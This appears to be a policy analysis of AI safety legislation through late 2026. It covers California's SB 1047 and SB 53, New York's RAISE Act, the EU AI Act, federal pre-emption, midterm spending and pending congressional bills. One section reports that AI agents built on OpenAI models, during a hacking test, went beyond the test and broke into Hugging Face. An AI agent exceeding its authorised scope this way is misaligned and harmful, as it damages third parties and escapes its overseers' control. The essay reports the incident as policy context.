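SB 53 is still binding policy. Safety plans used to be voluntary promises, but a developer that publishes one and then ignores it now breaks the law and faces a penalty. However, developers write their own plans, so they can make compliance easy by committing to little.

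Like SB 1047, SB 53 selects models by the amount of computation used to train them, and its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A small specialised model could escape it just as easily. Newsom signed it anyway, so his objection to a size threshold cannot alone explain his veto of SB 1047. His request for rules based on evidence is more consistent with his decisions, because the researchers he recruited had reported by the time he signed SB 53. The bill's lighter duties may have mattered as much as the report. Anthropic endorsed it, and other companies had less to oppose.

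New York's RAISE Act underwent a similar change. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 forbade developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and the maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

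Legislators in both New York and California voted to ban the release of dangerous models, but neither governor would accept the ban. Hochul negotiated changes to New York's bill, whereas Newsom vetoed California's, which left the state without a law for another year.

A bill can also address AI safety without binding anyone. The original version of California's SB 813, proposed by Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, would have let private organisations certify AI models and given their developers a defence in some lawsuits. Developers who did not want this defence could have ignored the scheme.

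### The European Union

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a product safety law. The draft placed the heaviest duties on uses such as hiring, lending and policing, and had no special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. National governments and the European Parliament began adding such rules in 2022 and 2023, as it became clear that companies would build many products on the same few models.

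In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the new duties with codes of conduct, partly to protect their own developers. The final law kept the duties, and Parliament approved it by 523 votes to 46 in March 2024. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test their models, reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The law's preamble lists help with making weapons and loss of human control among those risks. These duties have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

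Meta refused to sign the voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply, but it still has to obey the Act.

Fear of catastrophe probably influenced this part of the Act but little of the rest. The rest dates from two years before the Center for AI Safety's statement, and by December 2022 governments had already agreed that general-purpose systems needed rules. The warnings of 2023 may have helped the strictest duties survive opposition that November. But legislators also wanted to stop large American developers from passing all the responsibility to European companies that use their models, and this may have helped too.

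In 2026 the EU postponed the duties on high-risk uses of AI, including hiring and policing, from that August to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, which are the ones closest to catastrophic risk. The delayed duties depended on detailed technical standards that were not ready, and this may be enough to explain the delay. Critics who think concern about catastrophe distracts legislators from present harms might still see the different treatment as confirmation of their view.

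### Why Washington had no safety statute

In 2025, Congress made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and required platforms to remove them. By early December 2026, it had passed no comparable law on the general safety of advanced models. Republicans had led both houses for two years, and Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that they concentrated on supporting innovation.

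Much of the argument in Washington was about pre-emption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A presidential order cannot repeal a state law, and the office of Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, replied that "only Congress" could create a national framework that displaced state laws.

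Some later proposals combined federal duties with pre-emption of state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws. Such a bill might be stronger than SB 53. But a weaker federal law with the same override could leave developers with fewer binding duties than before, even though campaigners would have the federal statute they asked for.

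Trump preferred the voluntary accord of 29 September. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force later gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire the outside auditors that the accord's signatories had promised. It also describes the administration's existing practice as close to requiring approval before a model's release. Companies may well comply even without a legal duty, since few want to offend a president who can help or hurt their business.

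The administration's main argument against legal limits is that they would give China the lead in AI. Trump regards the industry as critical for global competition and, the Associated Press adds, as an engine for the stock market. The argument is stronger against some limits than others. A ban on training larger models could delay American companies by months, whereas writing an incident report takes a few days. It is also hard to see why an audit required by statute would make the US lose the race to China if the audit in the accord would not. A company can face lawsuits over a statute and cannot stop complying when a rival pulls ahead, but those burdens are much smaller than the loss of technological leadership.

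The administration did not apply the argument consistently either. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by the chipmaker Nvidia, it agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the company's H200 chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. Defenders of such sales say they keep China dependent on American technology. Still, one might expect officials whose main fear was China catching up to start by withholding the chips.

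### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and the agents went beyond the test. Nobody died, but it was a loss of control with a real victim, the kind of event campaigners had predicted would change minds.

It did lead members of Congress to write bills. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of $20 million a day.

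The bill might not have covered the break-in. It applies to systems that a company offers to others, and to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", but OpenAI had not released the model and the incident began during a test. Lieu and Moran probably had much of the text ready beforehand and introduced it when people were paying attention. Kingdon would have expected this, because policy windows close quickly, but it meant that the bill was based on an earlier understanding of the problem.

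The FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, also grew out of a draft they published in June, before the break-in. As introduced, the bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would stop states from imposing new duties on audits, risk disclosure and incident reports. Other bills respond more directly to hacking by AI agents. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two that would let people sue the developers or operators of such agents.

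None of this became law before the elections. By mid-September the window for acting before them was "essentially shut" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). The break-in was therefore a focusing event for legislators who write bills, but not for Congress as a whole. Judging by the poll for Bores's organisation that September, it did not push AI to the top of voters' concerns either.

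A scandal that autumn led to binding rules much faster. On 29 October the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed a former executive at Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer in Singapore, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Megaspeed already faced allegations that it had helped get restricted chips to China. Within 18 days the Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips through data centres abroad, and a week later it added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist.

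Commerce officials may already have been working on the rule, so the scandal may only have sped it up. They could act within weeks because Congress had given them power over exports years earlier, so legislators didn't have to vote. Nobody in the federal government had similar power over a developer that lost control of its agents. But the threats also differed, since one involved China and the other an American company's mistake.

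### Money and the midterms

AI interests spent heavily on both sides of the 2026 elections. Public First, which campaigns for stricter oversight and whose donors include Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei, spent more than $63 million. Its rival Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation and whose donors include the investor Marc Andreessen, spent at least $54 million. These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

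Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, ran for Congress in Manhattan and lost the Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Because his side spent nearly twice as much, his defeat is poor evidence that industry money decides elections. Other politicians may still have concluded that writing an AI law attracts well-funded opposition.

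The industry's side also suffered setbacks in the contest. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a planned $25 million gift to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees protested. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes AI-funded groups changing their tactics in response to a bipartisan backlash. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that both networks largely stopped backing candidates directly in most general elections.

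On 3 November Democrats won both houses of Congress. Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, including Wiener. Leading the Future had backed 48, of whom 41 had won when two races were still uncalled. Its record looks better because it gave to many politicians in safe seats. Those donations could buy access but not necessarily agreement. The group spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the new Republican governor-elect of Florida, but he came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors oppose.

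The clearest public victories were over data centres. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that opposition to them featured in the campaigns of Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. According to The Conversation, voters also approved local measures, including a 180-day moratorium in Maine and an outright construction ban in Ohio. Voters had the formal power to pass these measures themselves, so they did not have to persuade a legislature.

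### Congress after the election

On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would protect other electricity customers from the costs of data centres. The bill would also change how the federal government grants permits, and some of the 73 senators may have cared more about that. Still, a measure connected to AI won far more than 60 votes within a week of the election.

Members also wrote stronger safety bills. Hashim and colleagues counted three serious ones by 4 December, each of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

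| Bill | Main sponsors | How it would work |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside companies, federal safety standards, and limits on how fast capabilities may grow |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (Democrat) | A licence before a developer can release an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan (Democrat) | Evaluation by independent organisations, without binding federal safety standards |

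None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, although the FRONTIER Act originally aimed to. Trahan's Republican partner, Obernolte, had not yet signed on to her revision. The SAFE AI Act could restrict AI research done with little human involvement, but most of its provisions would not apply for 18 months.

Senator Bernie Sanders went further, telling the Senate in early December that AI development should be a national emergency. He has also proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, co-sponsored by Ro Khanna, a Silicon Valley Democrat. Some legislators' views had changed, since Khanna was one of eight California Democrats in Congress who urged Newsom to veto SB 1047 in August 2024.

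The Associated Press found that members still had no consensus on pre-emption or on which ideas should go into a final bill. They also disagreed about who should write the bill. Some Democrats wanted a special panel on AI, but incoming committee leaders lobbied against one to protect their own authority, according to Lau and colleagues.

The new Congress meets in January with at least 259 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If they all support a bill, they will need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. If Trump then vetoes it, they will need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him.

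The most immediate chance for a binding law was a proposal to limit chip exports to China. House leaders of both parties supported adding it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Lieu also wanted the Kill Switch Act passed before the old Congress ended, but in late November it was still in committee.

### Which explanations fit?

| Measure | Threat claimed | Who had to consent | Outcome | What is enforceable |
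|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Mass casualties, major cyberattacks | Both houses and the governor | Governor vetoed it | Nothing |
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | Both houses and the governor | Law since January 2026 | Safety plans and incident reports |
| RAISE Act | Similar catastrophes | Both houses and the governor | Governor signed it after amendments | Similar duties from January 2027 |
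| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Systemic risks, including loss of control | Parliament and most governments | Duties since August 2025 | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports |
| White House accord | Dangers of superintelligence | The president and six companies | They signed it | Nothing |
| Chip export rules | China's military and AI industry | Commerce Department | Tightened in November 2026 | Licences and a trade blacklist |
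| Local data centre measures | Water, bills, quality of life | Local voters | 40 of 41 passed | Local bans and moratoriums |

Low salience cannot fully explain why laws are missing, because California and New York passed theirs in 2025, when few voters cared much about AI. It may help explain why those laws are mild. When hardly anyone is watching, a governor has little to lose by removing a clause that companies dislike. Voters cared much more about data centres, and on that issue the public got nearly everything it voted for. But those voters did not need anyone else's consent, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of high salience from the effect of direct power.

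Veto points explain how a governor could stop a bill that large majorities had passed, but not why SB 53 succeeded, since it had to get past the same two houses and the same governor. The bill and the advice behind it had changed. In Congress, the leading safety bills were still drafts or in committee, so neither the 60-vote rule nor a presidential veto had yet stopped one. Legislators may have held back because they expected to lose, or the bills may simply have lacked support.

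The China argument is not enough to stop an AI law either. California and New York were competing with China as much as the rest of the country, and Newsom did not mention the argument in his veto message. It may matter more in Washington, where officials are responsible for national defence. But over the past two years Washington also had a president who opposed regulation, Republican majorities and the 60-vote rule, any of which could have produced the same result. The export rules show that fear of China can also lead to binding limits on sales abroad, though Nvidia's success in 2025 suggests that lobbying can overcome even that fear.

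Lobbying is hard to distinguish from honest objections because the arguments are often the same. Google may have opposed SB 1047 to protect its profits and Li to protect university research, and Newsom heard from both. The change from SB 1047 to SB 53 is consistent with either explanation, since the new bill gave companies lighter duties and also gave critics a law that assumed less about dangers nobody had yet measured. A separate vote on a clause that experts supported and companies opposed, or the reverse, would be a better test.

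Disagreement among experts has a similar limit as an explanation. It was prominent in 2024, and experts still had not settled how dangerous AI was when Newsom signed SB 53. Agreement was evidently unnecessary, since a cheap reporting duty can be worthwhile even if the danger is small, while a ban may not be. Expert disagreement therefore explains what AI laws contain better than why such laws are absent.

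Delay may explain more of the gap between public concern and binding law than campaigners admit. California took 19 months to get from the introduction of SB 1047 to the signing of SB 53, and the EU took more than four years to get from a proposal to the first duties on general-purpose models. By December 2026, less than five months had passed since the Hugging Face break-in, and the strongest bill in Congress was a few days old, so it was too soon to say that Congress had refused to act on the break-in. But if models improve as quickly as developers expect, a law that takes four years may regulate systems that nobody uses any more.
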